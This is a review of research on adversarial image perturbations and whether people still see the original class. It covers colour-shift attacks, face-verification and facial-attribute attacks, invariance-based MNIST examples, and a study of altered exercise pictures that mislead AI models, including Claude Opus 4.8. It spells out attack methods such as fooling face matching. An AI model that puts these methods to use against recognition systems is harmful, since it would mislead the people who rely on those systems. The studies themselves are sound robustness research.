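For example, moving a red pixel (200, 50, 50) a third of the way round the colour wheel makes it green (50, 200, 50), with the same value of 200.

On CIFAR-10, the attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, and an adversarially trained model's from 87.3% to 8.4%. A network trained on colour-shifted images was 69.1% accurate under the attack.

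Hosseini and Poovendran justify ignoring colour by citing shape bias, the finding in psychology that people name a new object by its shape more than by its size or texture. They report no study of whether people still recognised the recoloured objects, and rely on their own inspection of examples. They are probably right about CIFAR-10, since none of its ten classes depends on colour.

But some names still depend on colour, even if shape usually matters more. CIFAR-10 puts all birds in one class, so the experiment didn't test species. ImageNet has separate classes for the goldfinch, which is yellow, and the indigo bunting, which is blue. If an attack turned a goldfinch blue, a birdwatcher may well stop calling it a goldfinch. ImageNet also has a class for Granny Smith apples, which are green. If an attack turned one red and the classifier no longer labelled it "Granny Smith", most people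 would agree that the old label no longer fit.

Keeping the value unchanged doesn't always preserve the shape either. Hosseini and Poovendran treat value as carrying the object's structure, but pure red (255, 0, 0) and white (255, 255, 255) both have a value of 255. If the attack removed all the saturation from a red sign with white letters, the whole sign would turn white and the letters would disappear. This should be rare, because the attack tries small saturation shifts first.

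### Is it still the same person?

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) edit one attribute of a face, such as hair colour, intending to keep the person's identity the same. They attack face verification, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The attacker wants the program to match an altered photograph of Anna to Beth. The match is an error only if people don't also see Beth, so identity is the class here and hair colour is one of the other attributes.

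The attack begins with an image generator that makes an edited copy of the photograph, say with blonde hair. The edit alone almost never fools the program (at most 0.31% of cases). The attack therefore blends the original and the edited copy inside the generator, where each picture is a large grid of numbers called features:

f′ = β × f_original + (1 − β) × f_edited.

Each feature has its own weight β between 0 and 1, and the attack adjusts all the weights until the program matches the face to Beth. At the usual match threshold, this worked almost every time. A simpler version with a single weight for the attribute worked 0.08% of the time against the same program.

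The attack adjusts how much of each feature comes from each version to bring the face closer to Beth's, as the program measures it, so the result is not simply Anna with blonde hair. Both versions show Anna, so the blend probably still looks like her in most cases, but that needs checking.

Qiu and colleagues call the 17 attributes they edit "identity-preserving" because, they say, these mainly concern facial expression and hair colour. The 17 also include pale skin, eyeglasses and arched eyebrows. The researchers expect such edits to preserve identity, but they didn't measure whether people still recognise the faces.

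Qiu and colleagues ran a user study in which 77 participants made 2,620 judgments. Participants saw an original and an altered face together for two seconds, then took as long as they liked to choose the more "reasonably-looking" one. Five people judged each altered image. When the researchers' attack had to meet the strictest threshold for a match, participants chose the altered face 39.14% of the time, compared with 30.27% for a standard attack that changes individual pixels. With a looser threshold, the researchers' attack reached 45.42%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

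These figures measure plausibility, not identity. A flawless portrait of a stranger could also score 50%. Participants had the original in front of them, so the researchers could have asked whether the two pictures showed the same person. A better test would be to show participants the altered face beside other photographs of Anna and Beth and ask them which woman it shows. That would also identify faces that no longer look like either woman.

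Qiu and colleagues also attack a program that labels objects in street scenes, where it is easier to see what has survived. When they add a car next to a pedestrian, the program no longer detects the pedestrian. The scene has changed, but the pedestrian is still clearly visible.

### Attributes that only machines should misread

Someone who uploads a photograph for an identity check may not want other programs to work out their age or gender from it. Several groups have tried to protect such photographs with perturbations that should make a program misread the attributes the owner wants to hide, while every attribute looks the same to people.

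In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) developed an attack of this kind to test classifiers rather than to protect privacy. They trained a separate network for each of CelebA's 40 attributes and searched for the smallest perturbation, in a given direction, that would flip a network's prediction. They could flip the predictions for "Big Nose" and "Young" on most of 1,000 photographs, but couldn't flip any for "Wavy Hair" or "Wearing Necklace".

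Rozsa and colleagues checked their altered images with an automated score, PASS, and had no people check them. PASS lines up the original and altered images and then computes their structural similarity. They accepted an altered image if it scored at least 0.95. But a score for the whole picture can stay high when a small attribute is lost. The photographs are 178 × 218 pixels, so 5% of one is about 1,940 pixels, or a 44 × 44 square, which could contain a smile or a pair of earrings. If the similarity fell to zero in an area of that size and nothing else changed, the score would still be about 0.95. Their perturbations are faint noise, so people probably still see the same attributes, but a high score isn't enough to show this for any particular attribute.

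They also found perturbations that corrected a network's mistakes. The network had labelled a man in one photograph female, and a faint perturbation changed the label to male. Similar perturbations corrected nearly 73% of the training photographs that the networks had misclassified. People see the same face before and after the correction.

A perturbation that changes a network's answer about one attribute can also change answers about others. About 26% of the perturbations that flipped "Goatee" on one network also flipped "No Beard" on another. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, repeated the experiment with a single network that predicts all 40 attributes at once. On that network, more than 70% of the perturbations aimed at "Goatee" also flipped "No Beard", and more than half of those aimed at "Chubby" or "Young" also flipped "Attractive". These figures reflect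 links the network has learned between attributes, and people may see no change in any of those attributes in the same photographs.

Chhabra, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to control these side effects. The user lists which attributes to hide and which to preserve, and can leave out any that don't matter. The method searches for a small perturbation that flips the classifier's predictions for the first list and keeps those for the second. In one experiment, it flipped gender, smiling and attractiveness while keeping heavy makeup and high cheekbones. When it hid only the first three, the share of men the classifier labelled correctly fell from 87.7% to 3.9%.

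"Preserved" here means that the classifier still gives the same answer. Chhabra and colleagues offer example images as evidence about appearance. They tested identity with two face-recognition programs, whose accuracy changed little. No people judged appearance or identity. Agreement between recognition programs is weak evidence of how people would judge identity, since Qiu and colleagues were able to make such programs match a face to the wrong person.

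People's judgments matter most for the method in *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues, 2017), because it may well change a face's apparent gender. The researchers require the altered face to look similar "from a human perspective". Their network compresses and rebuilds a photograph, then combines it with an average face of the opposite gender, computed from tens of thousands of CelebA photographs. They tested the results on commercial software that classifies gender and matches faces.

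| Photographs | Gender errors, before | Gender errors, after | Faces matched, before | Faces matched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCT | 5.1% | 25.4% | 99.88% | 98.44% |
| LFW | 2.8% | 18.8% | 90.29% | 83.45% |
| AR-face | 9.3% | 26.9% | 94.97% | 90.81% |

("Faces matched" is the share of same-person pairs that the software accepts when it also accepts 1% of different-person pairs.)

The rise in gender errors could mean that the software misreads faces that people still read correctly, or that some faces now look more like the opposite gender to everyone. The training does little to prevent the second. The network first learns to reproduce each photograph closely, then trains to mislead a gender classifier. During this later training, no loss term directly rewards the opposite-gender version for resembling the original. The term for matching identity applies only to a version made with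 the average face of the person's own gender.

Mirjalili and colleagues didn't ask people what they saw, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Chhabra and colleagues nevertheless list the visual appearance of these faces as "Preserved" in their comparison of earlier methods. A simple check would be to ask people to label the gender in each photograph before and after the change.

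### Keeping what the task needs

Nobody can list every attribute of a picture, so showing that people see no difference in any of them is hard. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, the August 2026 study of exercise pictures that mislead AI systems, tests the narrower claim that the altered picture still contains what a student needs to answer the question. The question determines which attributes matter, so a person can check them. For a question about whether two magnets will attract each other, the picture has to show which poles face each other, but the background colour doesn't matter.

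The researchers altered 300 pictures by up to 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Three annotators each compared every altered picture with its original and said whether the two had the same answerable content, for a total of 900 judgments. The pictures appeared in random order, and annotators weren't told which one was altered or which wrong answer the attack was meant to produce. Hiding the wrong answer mattered because someone who knew it might look for traces of it in the picture. Hiding which picture was altered probably worked less well, since changes this large are often easy to see next to the original.

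Annotators answered "same" in 92.8% of the judgments, "unsure" in 5.2% and "different" in 2.1%. Excluding the unsure answers gives the 97.8% reported earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 95.3% to 99.0%. That rate is high for changes that reduced the average structural similarity to 0.580, but the comparison may be too easy. An annotator who can't quite read a number in the altered picture can look at the original, which a student wouldn't have.

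Another check avoids this problem. Five researchers with teaching experience estimated how likely students were to choose each answer. Each saw only one version of any question, without knowing which. On average, their estimate for the wrong answer the attack was meant to promote was 2.75 percentage points higher when the picture was altered. The 90% confidence interval, from 1.58 to 3.92 points, is within the 5-point tolerance set in advance, so the two versions count as equivalent. The interval also excludes zero, so the alteration seems to have made the wrong answer look slightly more tempting. However, these are only estimates, and no students answered the questions.

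The 97.8% also covers all the altered pictures, including the many that didn't mislead any AI system. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, answered 247 of the 300 original questions correctly and got 23 of those wrong after the pictures were altered. If about 2% of the 247 pictures, or five, had lost the content that students need, all five could be among the 23 in the worst case. More than a fifth of the apparent successes would then be questions that students couldn't answer correctly either. An annotator could settle this by judging those 23 pictures separately, probably in less than an hour.

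## Can a perturbation within the permitted size change the correct label?

A perturbation within the limits researchers commonly use can change an image's correct label or make it unclear, so an AI system's new answer may not be a mistake. On MNIST, one person with an image editor changed the digit that others read in 88% of cases without changing any pixel by more than 0.4, the limit covered by one defence's mathematical guarantee. On CIFAR-10, at the standard limit of 8 steps out of 255, more than a quarter of a leading classifier's errors were on images that people could no longer reliably match to their labels.

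A benchmark that copies each label from the original image can then go wrong in two ways:

| | Classifier keeps its old answer | Classifier changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the old label | Right, and scored as right | Wrong, and scored as wrong |
| People see a new class | Wrong, but scored as right | Possibly right, but scored as wrong |

The evidence from digits mostly concerns the lower left cell, and the evidence from photographs the lower right.

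### Invariance-based adversarial examples

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for images in the lower left cell:

f(x′) = f(x), but O(x′) ≠ O(x).

The classifier is *invariant* to a change that matters to people. Ordinary adversarial examples work instead because classifiers are too *sensitive* to unimportant changes.

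To show how far this can go, they built an ImageNet classifier that discards no information, so it can also run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and uses only 1,000 of them as class scores. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then turned the result back into an image. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. They got much the same result on an ordinary network by searching for such images.

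The same image can be either kind of adversarial example, depending on which image it was made from. Suppose people read a digit as a 5 and the classifier reads it as a 3. It is an ordinary adversarial example if the attacker started from a 5, and an invariance-based one if the attacker started from a 3. Without a size limit, invariance-based examples are trivial to produce, because any unaltered 5 that the classifier misreads as a 3 counts as a heavily altered 3. Tramèr and colleagues therefore require the altered image to lie within ε of the original. They also require people to see a definite new class, so smearing a digit until nobody can read it doesn't count.

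### How to turn an 8 into a 3 with few changes

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier can measure progress by watching its output. There is no such signal for people, so Tramèr and colleagues borrow the new digit from MNIST itself. To limit the number of changed pixels (ℓ0), their program works as follows:

1. Start with a test image, say an 8.
2. Take the training images of all other digits and make many copies of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. People should still read the copies as the same digits.
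3. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the researchers' example, it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the scale, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
6. Use an image generator to estimate how plausible each candidate is as a 3, and pick one on that basis.

The last three steps matter because most differences between an 8 and a 3 are accidental, such as a slightly longer tail. In the example, only one of the three clusters was needed to turn the 8 into a 3. On average, dropping the unneeded clusters halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

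In the simpler ℓ∞ version, the researchers choose the new digit in advance (a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4), find a suitable example of it, and move every pixel towards that example by up to ε. One member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

### What forty people read

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of those who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

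| Alteration | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Careless labelling can't explain these results, since everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and more than 90% agreed on the other two. But the percentages are imprecise. The 40 people made about 2,000 judgments of altered digits, spread over at least 300 images, so a single vote could often decide whether a digit reached 70%. An earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), also gives the two success rates as 55% and 21% in its table, but its text reports that only 48 and 14 digits in 100 met the 70% rule. The higher figures may include digits whose most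 common answer changed without 70% agreement.

Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 halves the contrast that must remain between ink and background, from about 0.4 to 0.2. This helps explain the large jump from 26% to 88% for the hand-altered digits. At the higher limit, an editor can fade the old stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, and a reader may easily take both for ink. The program did much worse than the human editor at 0.4, so its 37% reflects the program's weakness more than how many digits can change within the limit.

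### Why didn't a correct proof protect the classifier?

Zhang and colleagues had published a certified defence for MNIST at ε = 0.4. They could prove that, for at least 87% of the test digits, the classifier labels the original correctly and gives every image within that limit the same label. Tramèr and colleagues ran the classifier on their altered digits. On the 100 digits altered automatically, its labels matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its labels matched the human ones 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

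We would expect these figures from a classifier that repeats its old answer. People's labels changed for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-altered ones, so the old answer was still right for 63% and 12%.

The proof correctly shows that f(x′) = y for every x′ within 0.4 of the original, where y is the original's label. This implies that the classifier is accurate on x′ only if y is still the correct label, which no calculation about the network can establish. If people read x′ as a different digit, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

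The guarantee covers at least 87% of the digits, and a person could change the correct label of about 88% within the limit, so at least 75% of all digits fall in both groups (87 + 88 − 100). Each of these can be altered within the limit so that the classifier is certain to misread it. The classifier's true accuracy against the worst permitted change is therefore at most about 25%. The 88% comes from only 50 digits, but even at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, about 76%, the overlap is at least 63%.

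An example in the 2019 version shows how a classifier can have such a guarantee. The classifier first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so this hardly affects ordinary digits. If someone adds strokes at 0.4 to make a 1 look like a 4, people see a 4, but the first step erases the new strokes, so the network after it receives the same image as before. The classifier is very robust by the usual measure because its output doesn't depend on the added strokes.

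### Sensitivity against invariance

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model to avoid one kind of mistake makes it more prone to the other, because the pixel distance between two images doesn't reliably indicate whether people would label them differently, and for some images no limit ε is right.

The researchers compared several published defences with an undefended network on the altered digits that had received new human labels. At ε = 0.4, the undefended network's labels matched the human labels on 51% of them. A defence called Binary-ABS matched on 8%, although it scored 60% at the same limit when the original labels counted as correct. On the ℓ0 images, the undefended network scored 80% and the defences scored between 27% and 58%. This second comparison depends on which undefended network is used, because the one in the 2019 version scored 54%, lower than two of the defences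 did.

A better test is to train one kind of network at different limits. Tramèr and colleagues did this for values of ε from 0 to 0.4, and the networks trained at higher ε agreed with people less often on the altered digits. The harm also extended to larger perturbations than the benefit did. A network trained at ε = 0.2 got only 6% of digits right under an ordinary attack at 0.3, and at 0.3 and above it was more likely than an undefended network to miss a real change of digit.

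Tramèr and colleagues use a small mathematical model to explain why such networks don't do badly on ordinary test digits. In a simplified version, each image consists of two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and people judge the class by its sign. The second is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in the wider world, but in a tidied-up dataset it matches the class 95% of the time.

- A classifier that uses the first number is always right on unaltered images, but a shift of just over 0.5 changes its answer (as it should, since people's answer changes too).
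- A classifier that uses the second number is right 95% of the time and keeps its answer under any shift smaller than 1.

If a benchmark allows shifts of up to 0.99 and keeps the original labels for the shifted inputs, the first classifier scores 0% and the second scores 95%. Within that limit, an attacker can move the first number from +0.5 to −0.4. People then see the other class, but the second classifier, which the benchmark rates as robust, doesn't change its prediction.

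MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white. This makes the number of bright pixels a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, though it is a poor one in general, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel hardly affect it. The dataset also seems to contain no pairs of different digits close enough to show that a model is wrong to give the same answer for all changes within 0.4, so neither training nor testing exposes the problem.

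Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit on how stable any way of sorting images into classes can be, including a person's. For grey images of n × n pixels, take any class that contains at most half of all possible images. The fraction of its images that keep their class under every change of up to 2 + cn pixels is less than 2e^(−2c²). With n = 28 and c = 1.5, this means that for about 98% of the images in the class, some change to at most 44 of the 784 pixels moves the image out of the class.

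This figure is in the same range as the 26 pixels in Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks, but that may be a coincidence. The theorem counts every image that people would call a 3, the great majority of which are probably covered in specks, unlike any digit in MNIST. It also allows the new class to be "no digit". For ℓ∞, the bound is the full range from black to white, so we can't use it to judge whether 0.3 or 8/255 is safe.

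### Can training reduce both kinds of mistake?

Because the tidiness of the data is part of the problem, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits slightly during training before adding the worst-case noise. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, added such images to the training set. They generated the images with Tramèr and colleagues' program and had ten people label 500 of them, because the program's own labels proved unreliable. Retraining a standard network with the program's labels lowered its accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. With human labels, its accuracy was 95.0%. They tested the networks on digits that Tramèr and colleagues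 had altered by hand.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Norm-bounded attack, ε = 0.3 | Hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Norm-bounded attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Norm-bounded attacks, then invariance-based examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both gains 13 points on the hand-altered digits and loses 10 on the norm-bounded attack. It is the best of these options only if invariance-based examples make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks, which seems unlikely in practice. The differences are uncertain because both test sets contained only about 100 images. The network did better partway through training, with 87% and 76%, but the researchers found that point by looking at the test results.

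Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, doubled the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, to 16/255. At that size, some perturbations change the label a person would give and others don't. In one example, a frog starts to look like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still teaches the model to answer "frog". This conflict reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs, which fell from 81.1% to 64.9% when the training limit for one standard method rose from 8/255 to 16/255.

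Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, alternates between two kinds of altered image once the perturbations become large:

- To get images that should keep their label, the attack looks for a change that fools the classifier but scores as small on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The classifier has to give the same answer as for the original.
- To get images that may have changed their label, the attack ignores LPIPS. The target is a blend of the classifier's answer for the original and its answer for a heavily altered version, so a frog that looks partly like a deer no longer has to be entirely a frog.

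Addepalli and colleagues report better results than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. Instead of having people label the training images, they use the classifier's own prediction to estimate what people would see, reasoning that attacks on robust classifiers tend to produce images that resemble the new class. For testing at 16/255, they also rely on attacks that they expect to preserve labels. This is a sensible way to save money, but the gains at 16/255 are reliable only if those expectations are correct.

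They also assume, it now seems wrongly, that perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 never change the human label, and they require the classifier to resist all of them.

### Attacked photographs that no longer fit their labels

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues worked with MNIST because no classifier for photographs was robust enough to show the trade-off, though they expected it to appear later. They cited one study in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and another in which 32/255 could move CIFAR-10 images from one class towards another. Some defences were already designed to be robust at 32/255.

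*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, found that perturbations within 8/255 can change the correct label. Their best classifier correctly labelled 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the research team then labelled all 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that the classifier got wrong. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the unaltered versions, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked ones.

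The three people's average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, assuming they would have got the other 7,371 images right. This means they misread an average of about 954 of the 2,629 images that the classifier got wrong, or 36%. GPT-4 did worse, misreading 56%.

But the attack caused only some of the 954 mistakes. The researchers report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions. If they mean 25 percentage points, people also misread about 11% of the unaltered versions, or roughly 300 images. The attack would then account for about 650 mistakes, which is 6.5% of the test set instead of almost 10%.

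Bartoldson and colleagues also classify each attacked image. An image is valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images are invalid. For about 39% of the invalid images, a majority of the people made the same wrong choice as the classifier. The researchers call these images deceptive and the other invalid images ambiguous.

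The share of the classifier's errors that unclear images could explain therefore depends on the definition:

| What counts as unclear | Images | Share of the 2,629 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid by the researchers' rule | 727 | 28% |
| Misread by the average person | 954 | 36% |
| Misread by the average person because of the attack | about 650 | about 25% |

By any of these counts, people can still read most of the images that the classifier gets wrong, so the classifier remains much less robust than people are on these images.

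The count of invalid images may be too low, because lucky guesses can cause an image to be counted as valid. If four judges guess at random among ten classes, there is about a 5% chance that at least two are right. If the picture is clearly one of three animals but nobody can tell which, the chance rises to about 41%. The count may also be too high, because people with more practice on tiny, distorted photographs might recognise some of the 727.

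### Three judges and one attacked classifier

The three judges worked on the project, and the web page told them that the images were perturbed. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of judges and put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add judgments. More judges would make the estimate more precise, but it would still depend on the classifier. AutoAttack made these images to fool one network, and people seem to be easier to mislead with images made to fool an adversarially trained model. The same attack on an undefended network, also limited to 8/255, would probably yield far fewer invalid images. The human figure of about 90% is therefore specific to this set of images and doesn't measure how people would score against an attack designed to fool them.

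The researchers propose removing the 727 invalid images from the test set, which raises their classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and the human estimate to 96.46%. This correction is hard to apply to other classifiers because an attack on another network would alter the same photographs differently and might make different ones invalid.

The correction also favours their classifier, because people labelled only the images that it got wrong. Removing images only from the errors can raise a score but never lower it. Some of the 7,371 "correct" answers may be invariance-based errors, where, for example, the attack made a horse look like a dog and the classifier still answered "horse". Such cases may be rare here, because an attack that never changes the classifier's answer is not useful to the attacker, but nobody has counted them.

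The researchers offer a second argument for a ceiling near 90%. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated to unlimited resources. One fit levels off at a loss of 0.48 and another at 0.52. Their formula for converting loss to accuracy,

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss,

gives 90% for the first and 87% for the second. The closeness to the human estimate is suggestive, but it involves extrapolating far beyond any network they trained, and matching numbers don't show that invalid images cause the plateau.

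Invalid images can also affect training. In one example, the weaker attack used during training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the image kept the label "horse". This is the same conflict as with Addepalli and colleagues' frog, but at half the perturbation size.

### What a robustness score counts

The record has risen only slightly since. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), which compares the leaderboard's entries with ordinary classifiers, reports that the most robust entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 scores 75.28%. That entry comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which raised a trained network's score from 73.71% by suppressing small variations in its internal values. These variations carry much of a perturbation's effect but little useful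 information. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 74.97% with a different kind of network.

These two scores differ by 0.31 points, or 31 test images, while Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid images in a single run. The ranking of the two classifiers could easily depend on images that have no clear right answer. A larger gain is safer to interpret, but above roughly 90% a higher score could be a bad sign. If people see a new class in several per cent of the attacked images, a classifier can reach 100% only by giving all of those images their original label, as the certified MNIST classifier did.

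Varying ε by image might rule out some perturbations that change the correct label, while excluding fewer harmless ones than lowering ε for every image would. Addepalli and colleagues found that an image's contrast is related to whether a perturbation of a given size can change its label, and in the 2019 MNIST study, some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others.

A smaller first step would be to have people label a random sample of the attacked images for each leading classifier, including images it got right. If 300 sampled images scored as correct all kept their human label, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the answers scored as correct were invariance-based errors. Each of Bartoldson and colleagues' three judges labelled about nine times as many images for the errors alone.

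## Do perturbations made to fool machines also change what people see?

Perturbations from ordinary classifiers hardly change what people see, but equally large ones from an adversarially trained model can make most people name a different animal. In the previous section, the attacker deliberately changed how people read digits by altering them by hand. In most of the experiments below, the attacker works only with networks, and researchers then check whether people's answers shift in the same direction.

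### A glimpse of a cat

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested people who had only a moment to look at each image. They used ImageNet photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. To alter a photograph of a cat, they searched for a perturbation that made ten networks classify it as a dog, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. They treated the human visual system as another unseen network. They also blurred the outer parts of each image inside the networks, roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, so that the attack couldn't rely on detail that people don't see.

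The perturbation size was ε = 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The researchers wanted the perturbation to be noticeable but small enough that someone with unlimited time would still see the original class. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

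People make mistakes at that speed even with unaltered photographs, and any added noise could cause more. Elsayed and colleagues therefore used two controls:

- They turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. The amount of noise stays the same, but the noise no longer lines up with the photograph. On two networks that had played no part in creating the images, the flipped version changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers, while the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.
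- They removed the correct answer. For example, participants might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" (with ε = 40) and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". A general loss of quality shouldn't favour either answer.

When no correct answer was available, people chose the attack's target more than half the time in all three groups, and most often with spiders and snakes. When the correct answer was available, they made more mistakes on the attacked images than on those with flipped noise, though the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment again and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect is real, but the same kind of image fooled the test networks more than half the time.

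Elsayed and colleagues had to decide what it means to fool a person. If an error is any answer that differs from the human label, people can never be wrong. So they treated hurried people as the classifier and unhurried people as the source of the correct labels. They assumed that unhurried people would still see the original class in the perturbed images, and invited readers to check this by looking at the examples.

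Veerabadran and colleagues later tested the assumption on the cats and dogs with 50 online participants and no time limit. People chose the wrong animal for 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the control images. So with enough time, people usually still saw the original animal, but the gap remained. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the perturbation may hide parts of the picture that people need to tell a cat from a dog, which may also explain some of the effect under time pressure.

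### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the perturbations much smaller, with ε = 2, 4, 8 or 16. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side until the participant chose one. Both versions obviously show the same thing, so even a weak influence from the perturbation can tip the choice. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 online participants. Each participant judged 96 pairs, plus eight with an obvious answer to catch people who weren't paying attention.

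| The two versions | Question | Predicted choice, above 50% | Possible alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for networks, and one made less so | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points | The attack only sharpens or blurs the cat |
| An omelette pushed towards "cat", and one with the same perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points | People choose the more distorted image |
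| An omelette pushed towards "cat", and one pushed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (or truck-like) | 5 to 7 points | People interpret an odd question differently |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over all perturbation sizes. The omelette stands for many photographs, and the experiments also used other target classes.)

Each design makes up for a weakness in another. In the omelette experiment with a cat and a truck, people chose differently between the same two images depending on the question, which wouldn't happen if they were just picking the sharper or the noisier one. For the mirrored perturbations, a separate control showed that people found the attacked image more distorted but didn't base their choices on this.

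The bias grew with ε but was already measurable at 2 steps, where people in the cat-and-truck type of experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time. If the four perturbation sizes were equally common, that figure comes from about 9,300 choices, and random guessing would rarely differ from 50% by more than one point. A network that wasn't used to create the images made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. If people and the network chose at random whenever the perturbation didn't sway them, it swayed people in 4% of the trials (2 × 0.52 − 1) and the network in 71%.

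The networks also predicted poorly which images would sway people. The image-by-image correlation between a network's bias and the human bias was between 0.13 and 0.29.

### A biased choice and a changed percept

None of these choices shows that anyone saw a cat. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) say that neither picture in such a pair looks anything like a cat, and that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They had to pick one because the experiment had no "neither" button. When Veerabadran and colleagues had people classify single images, the participants made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. People therefore mostly give the image the same label, and a classifier that answers "cat" is still wrong.

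The result matters more for whether perturbations are strictly imperceptible. If people could not distinguish the two omelettes at all, their choices would split evenly. A split of 52% to 48% means that the visual system picks up some of the perturbation, even when people don't feel that they see it. Asking people whether they notice a difference could miss this effect, and perturbations can carry information about a class that people overlook.

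Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use such perturbations to influence many people slightly, for instance by making a politician look more trustworthy. They haven't tested this, and their experiments were designed to magnify small influences. A voter who sees one photograph of a politician isn't comparing it with a nearly identical copy, and their impression will come mostly from the face, the caption and what they already believe. I expect the effect on voters to be smaller, if there is one.

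How strongly the perturbations biased people also depended on the kind of network used to make them. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring regions, and self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Both kinds biased people slightly. When participants saw one of each at ε = 16 and had to say which looked more like the target class, they chose the self-attention version about 60% to 63% of the time. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people were somewhat more likely to choose the image whose perturbation had stronger edges. The blurring that imitates the eye gave no clear benefit.

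### From dog to frog

Perturbations made using adversarially trained models have much larger effects on what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used photographs of dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They perturbed each photograph in two ways, to move a network away from the correct answer and to move it towards a chosen wrong one. The networks differed only in their training. One was a standard model, and the others were trained on images with perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 1, 3 or 10.

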